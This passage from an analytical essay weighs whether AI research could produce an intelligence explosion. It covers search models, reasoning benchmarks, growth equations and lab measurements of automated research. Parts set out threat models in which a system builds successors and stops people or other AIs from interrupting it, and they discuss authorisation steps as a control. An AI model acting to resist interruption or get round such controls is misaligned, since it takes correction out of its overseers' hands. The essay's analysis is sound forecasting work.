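The chance that system A has solved the problem is about 40 per cent after ten tries, 95 per cent after 59 and 99.4 per cent after a hundred. If each try takes an hour, system A has a 5 per cent chance of solving the problem in the first hour, while a copy that runs a hundred times as fast almost certainly solves it in that time. System B has no chance on any try, so more tries do not help. It is in the same position as Vinge's dog, and the disagreement is about how many problems in AI research put a system in that position.

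The test matters as much as the speed. Without it, system A has about five right answers and 95 wrong ones after a hundred tries, and can't tell them apart unless the right answer recurs more often than any wrong one. Even a slightly unreliable test may be inadequate when right answers are rare. If the test accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 84 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. But if system A solves a harder problem only once in 10,000 tries, the same test accepts about 100 wrong answers for every right one.

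A tiny chance of success can also be useless in practice. Walsh pointed out that even exponential improvements in computing cannot keep up with some problems, because the work they require grows faster. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step and only one that works. A system that cannot tell the choices apart has 10²⁰ sequences to search, while one with the judgement to narrow each step to two choices has about a million. The first system would have to run nearly 100 trillion times as fast as the second to match it. For a three-step proof, it would have to run only 125 times as fast.

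This advantage disappears if the system can check each step separately, because even blind guessing then needs at most 200 tries for the whole 20-step proof. Speed is therefore most valuable where a system can detect partial progress, and capability where it learns only at the end whether it was right.

In chess, both fast search and good judgement can produce strong play. According to Yudkowsky, Garry Kasparov could compete with IBM's computer Deep Blue while examining about two moves a second to its two billion, though the usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million positions a second. Kasparov's judgement made up for most of this gap, although Deep Blue won their 1997 match. Later programs became far stronger than Kasparov on modest hardware, which suggests that better judgement can replace a great deal of search in machines too.

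In AI research, ideas are often easy to generate but take a lot of resources to test. A system that can list a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon gains little from listing them faster. It would gain more from an increase in capability that let it predict which ten were worth testing.

### Whether longer reasoning raises ability

Developers can now set how much a model reasons before it answers, so researchers can test how much extra reasoning helps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, and each model tried every question six times. The main score was the chance of a model getting all four versions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

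More reasoning raised this score by 28.5 percentage points on questions about following strict constraints, and by about 26 on manipulating symbols according to rules. It added only 5.7 points on reading text in images and 1.9 on counting objects. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic questions when it reasoned for longer, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones.

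One plausible explanation is Hutter's limit on what an agent can do with limited information. A model that has misperceived a picture reasons from false premises, no matter how long it reasons. A text question usually contains everything the model needs, and the model can check its own work.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, offers some support for the importance of cognitive capability. It compared models that answered directly with the same models in an agent loop, software that lets them work through a task in many steps. Across 387 tasks, misidentifications of objects and people fell by about a fifth with the loop, as did errors about which way something was facing. Cases in which a model mistook overlap in a flat image for alignment in space only fell from 102 to 101. The agents also took more steps on tasks they failed than on tasks they solved.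 Harder tasks probably take longer, so this does not mean that the extra steps did harm, but they were clearly not enough to solve those tasks.

It is less clear whether longer reasoning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Kelly and colleagues favour reliability, because nearly every model could answer at least one question in nearly every group even with little reasoning. But a model that always solved three of the four versions in a group and never the fourth would also meet that standard. Their results for single questions suggest that reasoning does more than improve reliability. With little reasoning and four tries, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got at least one right answer on 86.4 per cent of questions. With maximum reasoning, it was right on 91.7 per cent of single tries. One long attempt therefore beat four short ones, even if a perfect test picked the best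 of the four. But the long attempt used about 200 times as much reasoning as a short one, so a fairer comparison would allow many more short attempts.

Systems A and B are also difficult to tell apart in practice. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the models' shortfall on the main score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. But system A, with its 5 per cent chance of success, would fail six times in a row about 74 per cent of the time. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual perception, found that for 16 per cent of its 2,876 items, all eight models failed on all three runs. Even 24 failures do not prove that an item is impossible, because 24 attempts with a 5 per cent chance of success each would all fail 29 per cent of the time.

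These tests use tasks that people find easy, and Kelly and colleagues selected the questions because models had failed them, so they provide little evidence about hard research problems. AI research consists largely of code, text and numbers, so the large gains on symbolic tasks are probably a better guide to the loop than the failures at counting mugs. Kelly and colleagues mention, among recent achievements, a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematics has exceptionally reliable tests and little need for experiments, so one would expect extra thinking to help most there.

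### Familiar thinking on better equipment

Another objection to the capability view is that machines will never think in ways that humans can't. Its proponents argue that people who use the word "superintelligence" usually point to faster signals, larger memories, and copies that can share what they learn, none of which is a new kind of thought. They add that an expert can explain any idea to a patient learner, given enough time. They still consider AI dangerous, but they expect ordinary mistakes on a much larger scale rather than plans humans can't understand.

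According to the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, so later minds can be faster but not more general. Yudkowsky traced the inspiration for the theorem to the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, which implies that one sufficiently general computer can simulate any other.

He replied that simulating a mind is different from having its abilities. An immortal person who cannot understand linear algebra but can follow simple instructions on an endless paper tape could, in principle, simulate John von Neumann by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person turning the tape still would not. Even if only the results matter, the person and the tape could produce them only after somebody had written von Neumann's mind onto the tape, and unlimited time does not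 supply that program.

The argument from explanation has a similar gap, because following a discovery is much easier than making one. A student can learn calculus in a year, but mathematicians took many generations to develop it. An intelligence explosion requires systems that find improvements their predecessors would not have found in any practical amount of time. Those improvements need not be beyond human understanding. A machine that thought in entirely familiar ways could find them just by judging better which plausible step to try next.

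## The case for understanding and control

A system that is good at judging which step to try next also needs to know what people have already discovered, and to be able and allowed to take the step. Jilk (2017) argues in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion requires a humanlike grasp of concepts and language. Luuk emphasizes control more, arguing that intelligence and knowledge achieve little without it.

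### Two requirements for an uncontrolled explosion

Jilk compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear one. The designers of the first fission bombs had to ensure that enough neutrons from each split atom split others, and that the reaction went far enough before its own energy scattered the material. He derived two similar requirements for AI. Each system in the sequence must aim to build a more intelligent successor, or to improve itself, and must be able to do so without human help. It must also be able to stop people and other AI systems from interrupting the work.

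These requirements apply only to an explosion that nobody can stop. A company that wanted an intelligence explosion could supply the chips, electricity and approval for every round of improvement. Progress might accelerate just as much, but the company could still end it by withdrawing its help.

Jilk argued that both abilities depend on a "conceptual-linguistic faculty". In his account, a concept joins a word to "semantic contents", the graded, overlapping impressions people build up from experience. Someone who passes a certain building may think of the word "bank", then of a mortgage, and then picture moving money between accounts before a payment is due. Words and experiences bring each other to mind, and the context affects which ones. Older AI programs that linked symbols to other symbols lacked this faculty because their symbols did not refer to anything in the world. The image classifiers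 of 2017 had some connection to the world, but their labels did not interact with each other.

A system needs understanding to build successors because people record their knowledge mostly in words, diagrams and tools. Suppose it reads all the equations of physics, many of which contain the speed of light. To use them, it has to work out what "light" refers to. Examples such as the sun and lightning are not enough, because it also has to recognise the instruments that produce and measure light, and to tell a physics textbook from a poem. Programmers could enter the speed of light by hand, but they would face the same problem with the next concept.

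Without access to human knowledge, a system would have to rediscover much of it before it could design a computer chip, starting with how to find and refine minerals. Humans took about 100,000 years to get from modern brains to the verge of AI. Jilk expected a machine to be quicker, but still much slower than what people usually call a slow takeoff. He could not rule out a shortcut that humans have missed. But a system that took one would have less knowledge of the world than people do, and people could exploit that gap to stop it.

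To anticipate how people might resist it, a system also has to understand their motives and plans, including plans meant to deceive it. In the Second World War, for example, the Allies hid the fact that they had broken the German Enigma code. An opponent that relied on simple statistics about past behaviour would be easy to mislead in this way.

Jilk also considered a system that improves only its own software and so does not need to understand the physical world. He argued that it could not add to its hardware without people and would have no worrying effects outside the computer. The argument about outside effects is weak, because a company running such a system in its data centre would presumably sell or use the results. The argument about hardware matters only if the system needs more chips, a need that believers in a software-driven explosion dispute.

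### Whether the warning sign has come and gone

In 2017 no AI system had the faculty Jilk described, and he called progress towards it a "harbinger of superintelligence". He hoped this warning would give people time to stop an explosion before a system could resist them. Developers can build a system to pass a particular test, so he advised observers to check both its behaviour and whether its internal workings support rich, overlapping concepts that change with context.

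Language models now do much of what his argument requires. They can read a manual or a research paper and apply it to a new problem. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that the company's developers add to its codebase, according to *Fortune* (Nolan, 2026).

The internal workings of language models are harder to judge. They have graded, overlapping representations that depend on context. But Jilk thought semantic contents develop through perception and movement, whereas these models learn largely from text, and they still make elementary mistakes about pictures. If they lack the human faculty, then a system can use a great deal of human knowledge without it, so his central claim was too strong. If they have it, the sign appeared years ago and no uncontrolled explosion has followed. His phrase "substantial functional similarity" to the human faculty is too vague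 to settle which is true, and he admitted that it was somewhat vague.

A necessary condition for an intelligence explosion is more useful for forecasting before it is met. In 2017 one could argue that an explosion was not close because no machine understood language. That argument no longer works now that machines can use language, but this ability does not indicate how much else is missing or how long it will take to develop.

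Working backwards from his requirements, Jilk suggested a stricter test: whether a system understands enough human knowledge to build its own successor. Current systems fall short of this. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Performance also varies widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail at complex coding for inference about three quarters of the time.

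In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to independent research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on running its model and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

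The sample was only two papers, the graders knew they were reading a machine's work, and developers have released stronger models since. But the result fits OpenAI's description of its own agents, in which the agents do the work and people choose the direction. To build a better successor without human help, an AI system would have to choose the direction as well as do the work.

An AI model that fully trains its successor may not be far off. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. The successor would still have to be better than the model that trained it, and a system cannot in general prove that its successor is better. Outsiders might struggle to tell how close such a system was. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are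 improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Intelligence and techne

Tools store knowledge that people can use without fully understanding it. An ordinary engineer with a laptop can solve problems that would have defeated Archimedes, but few people would conclude that the engineer is more intelligent. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological tools. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, while intelligence has changed little.

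They add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines would overtake the people with the least techne long before those with the most. The transition would therefore probably be prolonged rather than explosive. They conclude that human organisations could keep AI under control, and that working out how makes more sense than assuming they can't.

Vinding (2020) argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that nearly all people and machines already contribute, knowingly or not, to the economy that makes better machines possible. On this view, asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but he sees recent trends in growth and in hardware as reasons to doubt that an explosion will happen.

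The variation alone does not imply a prolonged transition. A wide range takes a long time to cross only if progress is slow relative to its width, and whether progress would accelerate is the point in dispute. Machines can also acquire some kinds of techne much faster than people. A person needs years to learn a large collection of programming tools, while a developer can give a new model access to all of them on its first day. The argument for a prolonged transition is stronger for hardware than for software, because physical tools such as chip factories cannot be copied like files.

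### Three routes to impact

Luuk separates intelligence from knowledge more formally. If two systems have the same knowledge, amount of computing, and way of testing hypotheses, the more intelligent is the one whose proposals pass the tests more often, with extra credit for ranking the good ones first. Knowledge means the relevant facts a system can access without doing new experiments or gaining new permissions.

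His formula for a system's impact, which he calls competence, has three terms:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Here I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The term IKC covers discovery, in which a system uses intelligence to extend its knowledge and then acts on the result. KC covers existing know-how, such as a recipe that even a system with little intelligence can follow. C covers the effects of authority alone, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm.

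If all three scores are 1, competence is 3. It falls to 2 without intelligence, to 1 without knowledge, and to 0 without control. But this ranking comes from the way Luuk wrote the formula, so it is not evidence that control matters most. He describes the formula as an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, and support for it has to come from examples.

Luuk's main example is Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. Luuk argues that a superintelligent system would also depend on evidence that nobody has gathered yet. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for instance, but did not detect it until 2012. Ord, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, agrees that even an optimal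 reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge.

The Archimedes example is less persuasive for a system that starts with most of what humanity has written down. Such a system might find much that people have missed in existing results. Luuk accepts this possibility but replies that the bottleneck would then move from knowledge to control.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* similarly argues that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so an AI cannot overcome them just by improving its own design. But people can relax those limits, and they have reasons to. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points to the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China, and Luuk acknowledges commercial pressure to give AI systems broad permissions. A more capable system is more useful with those permissions, so a gain in intelligence may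 lead its owner to grant it more control. The formula scores intelligence and control separately and does not include this effect.

### Six conditions for a fast takeoff

Luuk applies these ideas to scenarios in which a superintelligent system causes a catastrophe within minutes, days or at most a couple of weeks. He breaks them into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs from the start or has to acquire it.
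3. If it has to acquire that knowledge, it does so quickly.
4. It quickly turns knowledge into decisive control.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do so.

The scenario needs all six conditions, except that the system can skip the third if it already knows enough. Luuk assumes the sixth and concentrates on the third and fourth. If a system has to invent something physical, he expects experiments to delay it by months or years. If it already has the knowledge, organisations can still slow it down by requiring independent approval for important actions. He considers purely digital scenarios the main exception, because tests there can be almost instant and there may be no approval step.

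The list helps show where two people disagree. But it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion itself, because it begins with a system that is already superintelligent. AI research could accelerate rapidly and produce that system even if every later step were slow.

Luuk also counts anything that takes months to years as slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century of technological progress happening in a few years, and even that would be slow by this standard.

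### A limit on the gain from intelligence

The part of Luuk's argument most relevant to research is a bound on how much intelligence can speed up a search. Suppose a system chooses which hypothesis to test next from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. Its skill, β, is the probability that it goes straight to the best one. The rest of the time it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that its next test is productive is therefore:

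π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. A system with a skill of 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and one with a skill of 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. On average, the first needs about 1.1 tests per success and the second about 5.3. If every test takes the same time, the more skilled system is about 4.8 times as fast.

The advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, because random picks succeed less often and more of the progress comes from skill. If all hypotheses are productive, skill makes no difference. If half are, the more skilled system is 1.7 times as fast, and if one in a hundred is, it is 8.3 times as fast. As the productive share r approaches zero, the gain approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, the maximum however difficult the problem.

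The limit of 9 depends on giving the weaker system a skill of 0.1, a value Luuk chose rather than measured. With a skill of 0.01, the limit would be 90. With no skill, there would be no limit, because the weaker system would rely entirely on luck and could take arbitrarily long if good hypotheses were rare enough. Luuk excludes this case, although it is close to that of Vinge's dog and matters most to people who think capability drives an explosion.

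The cap on skill also rules out a long series of large gains. Skill cannot exceed 1, so the successor to a system with a skill of 0.9 could be at most 1.11 times as fast in this calculation. An intelligence explosion among such systems would soon stop, but only because the scale ends at 1.

### The simulations

Luuk tested the bound in a simulated search with 100 real hypotheses. The value of each one depends on some of the others, and an agent cannot test some of them until it has confirmed the ones they build on. Most settings also include useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. Two settings also require authorisation for ten hypotheses that many others depend on, as an organisation might if it wanted a person to answer for each important step. Authorisation makes a test take 20 times as long in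 the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one.

He ran each setting 100 times at each of five skill levels. For three of those levels, the table shows the average time an agent took to make its last available improvement.

| Setting | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Skill 1 | Gain from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
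| Most knowledge available, some useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

The gains range from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. Intelligence adds little when the remaining problems are easy, and when useless hypotheses make them hard, it adds a lot mostly because the less skilled agent wastes so much time. The skilled agent still takes about as long as before, so its progress is slow if each test is slow.

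Even a perfect agent needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This difference follows mostly from the assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long. It shows that a large gain over a slow competitor can still leave a long wait, but not how long real tests have to take.

In the digital setting, authorisation cuts the gain from intelligence from 8.6 to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that such steps slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true in relative terms, because the skilled agent takes 4.9 times as long as before and the less skilled one 1.6 times. But authorisation adds more time for the less skilled agent, about 56 units compared with 41. The skilled agent also still finishes in about a third of the time the less skilled one takes.

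His own figures also count against his advice to restrict control rather than intelligence, because lower intelligence delays progress more than authorisation does, at least for the values he chose. In the digital setting, authorisation lengthens the skilled agent's search from 10.5 units to 51.5, but reducing its skill to 0.1 lengthens it to 90.3. In the physical setting, the search takes 1,846 units with authorisation and 8,753 with reduced skill.

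Luuk replies that if a takeoff is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and that if it is slow, restrictions on control and knowledge will also work. This is unconvincing because a developer can limit intelligence in advance by not training the system. He argues more convincingly that limiting intelligence leaves the routes through control and knowledge open. A mediocre system with access to critical infrastructure could still do great damage by following a recipe or making a mistake.

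### What the model leaves out

No agent in the simulation becomes more intelligent. Luuk argues that the model still includes self-improvement on a small scale, because some confirmed hypotheses let the agent test many others. But agents at every level of intelligence end up with about the same improvements, and intelligence affects only how soon they get there. The model therefore cannot represent a system that finds something its predecessor would never have found, which an explosion in Good's sense requires.

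In the model, tests also always give the right answer and the agent always understands it, which is not always true of real research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied proposed directions very similar to those of the human authors, so they were not obviously bad at choosing hypotheses. But they then rejected those hypotheses based on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for running the AI model unspent. Much of their weakness lay in designing convincing tests and recognising when they had not answered the question, and a single score for choosing hypotheses measures neither skill.

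The bound's most important omission is that intelligence can shorten tests. Suppose a project needs ten successes, one hypothesis in ten is productive, and each test takes 100 days. A system with a skill of 0.1 needs about 53 tests, or 5,300 days. One with a skill of 0.9 needs 11 tests, or 1,100 days. But if the more skilled system first spends 200 days developing and checking a method that cuts each test to ten days, it finishes in about 310 days. That makes it 17 times as fast as the less skilled system, although the bound allows a gain of at most 9.

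Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which researchers have to test at the old speed. That is true, but they only have to test the method once, and it then saves time on every later test. He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation does not include this possibility.

Some tests will resist this kind of improvement. A drug trial that looks for effects after five years takes five years unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the result. But people can often work on shortening a test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, believe that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, but they still examine whether a bottleneck can be eased. For example, when somebody objects that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, they ask whether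 simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

AI researchers already use scaling laws to test some ideas with less compute. They train a series of small models and estimate from the results how a much larger one would perform, so they can reject many ideas without a full training run. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and researchers still need large runs to confirm the most important ideas. But a system that was better at designing small experiments could reduce the number of large ones, and a forecast that assumes a fixed amount of compute per test would leave out that gain.

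## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

A company with a fixed stock of chips can enlarge its automated workforce, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Those researchers then look for further improvements, which get harder to find once the easy ones have been made. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires the workforce to grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

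Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates diminishing returns with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. Doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher does it in two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then take three months to write six papers, and four take four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

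Each doubling also doubles the research workforce, so the wait for the next one shrinks if the work needed grows by less than a factor of two, and lengthens if it grows by more. For example, if each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, returns are diminishing, but the waits still shrink from 2 months to 1.5 and then to just over 1, and the whole infinite series takes eight months.

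### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software. Apart from a constant, it is:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the software and E is research effort, measured as a number of equally good researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

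The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers make progress at about 76 per cent of their former pace once the software is twice as efficient. If β were 0, past discoveries would not make new ones any harder.

When people do the research, E grows only if the company hires more of them. When AI does all of it, E is the compute available for running AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Models have used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a human researcher up to a working day. If AI systems could match an expert researcher's daily work with that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A software advance that halved the compute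 needed for each one would raise that to 40 million.

With a fixed number of chips, E is therefore proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. When effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Suppose r is 1.5 and human researchers double efficiency every six months. Their effort has to double every nine months to sustain that pace. An automated workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, which is every six months at first, so it grows faster than necessary and progress speeds up. If r is two thirds, effort has to double every four months, and an automated workforce grows too slowly to sustain the pace.

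With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes less than two months, and all ten take about 35 months. With the values swapped, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The tenth then takes 21 months, and all ten take about ten years.

Speed does not depend on r alone. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1, r is again 1.5, but the same ten doublings take only about 20 months. Progress can be rapid for a while even when r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

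### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers in three fields of AI. They also tried a second method based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending from 2022 to 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses rough growth rates for the leading companies. Eth and Davidson report the figures from Erdil and colleagues and add their own judgement about what such studies miss.

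| Source | Basis of the estimate | r |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers in three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 |
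| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Growth at leading companies | about 1 |
| Eth and Davidson | Judgement, with growing hardware | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Judgement, with fixed hardware | 0.5 to 2 |

The figure of 0.96 follows from growth rates that Ho and Whitfill give. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of training language models tripled each year.

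The estimates based on papers are higher but very uncertain. For language models, the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below it, one to 0.73 and the other to 0.38.

Neither way of measuring effort is good. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute misses the academic research that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, in which case including it would raise r.

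More seriously, compute was growing quickly at the time, so extra chips may account for some of the progress. This problem also affects the work of Gundlach and colleagues. If a larger workforce can only partly make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments, Ho and Whitfill would cut their estimates to a third of their original values, which puts them all below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, but their two models gave divergent results.

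Eth and Davidson raise r by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts, and possibly by another factor of two for gains in capability. They then lower it because hardware would stay fixed. All three adjustments are reasonable, but they are guesses, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across the threshold. The evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is plausible, but doesn't show that it is likely.

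### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. They average the paper-based estimates across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months.

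A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast. If λ is 0.6 and β is proportionally lower, r stays the same, but reaching the tenfold pace takes about 37 months. Efficiency must also double roughly 20 times instead of 8.5, which is a millionfold improvement instead of about 360-fold. This leaves much more time for r to fall below 1, which Chan and colleagues agree must happen eventually because of physical limits.

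In another respect, the calculation is cautious because it assumes progress starts at today's pace. A company that replaced a few thousand human researchers with tens of millions of artificial ones would presumably speed up at once. Eth and Davidson thought efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that it might then double every month or two.

The growth equation gives a far larger jump. If the workforce grew ten-thousandfold and λ were 0.6, progress would be about 250 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take six months would take about 17 hours. This is hard to believe, since many experiments take longer than that. Economists have tested the equation on workforces that grow by a few per cent a year, and it includes no limit on how many people can usefully work at once.

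Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This figure reasonably summarises one group's judgement, but its inputs are too uncertain for it to be strong evidence.

### How much research AI already does

In these models, the loop is complete only when AI does all the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) tracks how close the company is to that point. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude then investigated how staff carried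 out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated they were.

By August 2026, AI led 26 per cent of this work, up from 1 per cent in March, according to Chan and colleagues. Leading meant completing most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none was fully autonomous. The rise is very fast, but the evidence is less convincing because Claude did the grading.

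The share of tasks that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would finish ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

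OpenAI similarly reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Counting each agent-day as a day of research effort would therefore overstate E considerably.

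The agents' success rates on both short and long tasks generally rose between January and July. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Researchers who ran experiments averaged more of them in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. However, the company's compute also grew considerably over the same period, so the agents may not be the only cause of the increase.

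It is unclear how much all this work accelerates overall progress. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that speeding up researchers fivefold would be enough.

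The two positions imply very different values of λ. If a fivefold increase in effort doubles the pace, λ is about 0.43, and if doubling the pace takes a 40-fold increase, λ is about 0.19. Both are far below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. The figures are not strictly comparable, because compute grew along with the number of papers, whereas this dispute is about speeding up people alone. Still, if λ is this low, an explosion is possible only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises very slowly.

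*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the fourfold figure to test whether the loop already sustains itself. The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Each doubling of training efficiency has historically raised that score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

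In February 2025, AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between then and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, each point added about 9 per cent. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research depends on more than people's work. But 9 per cent is an average over the period, and the effect of each point has probably grown.

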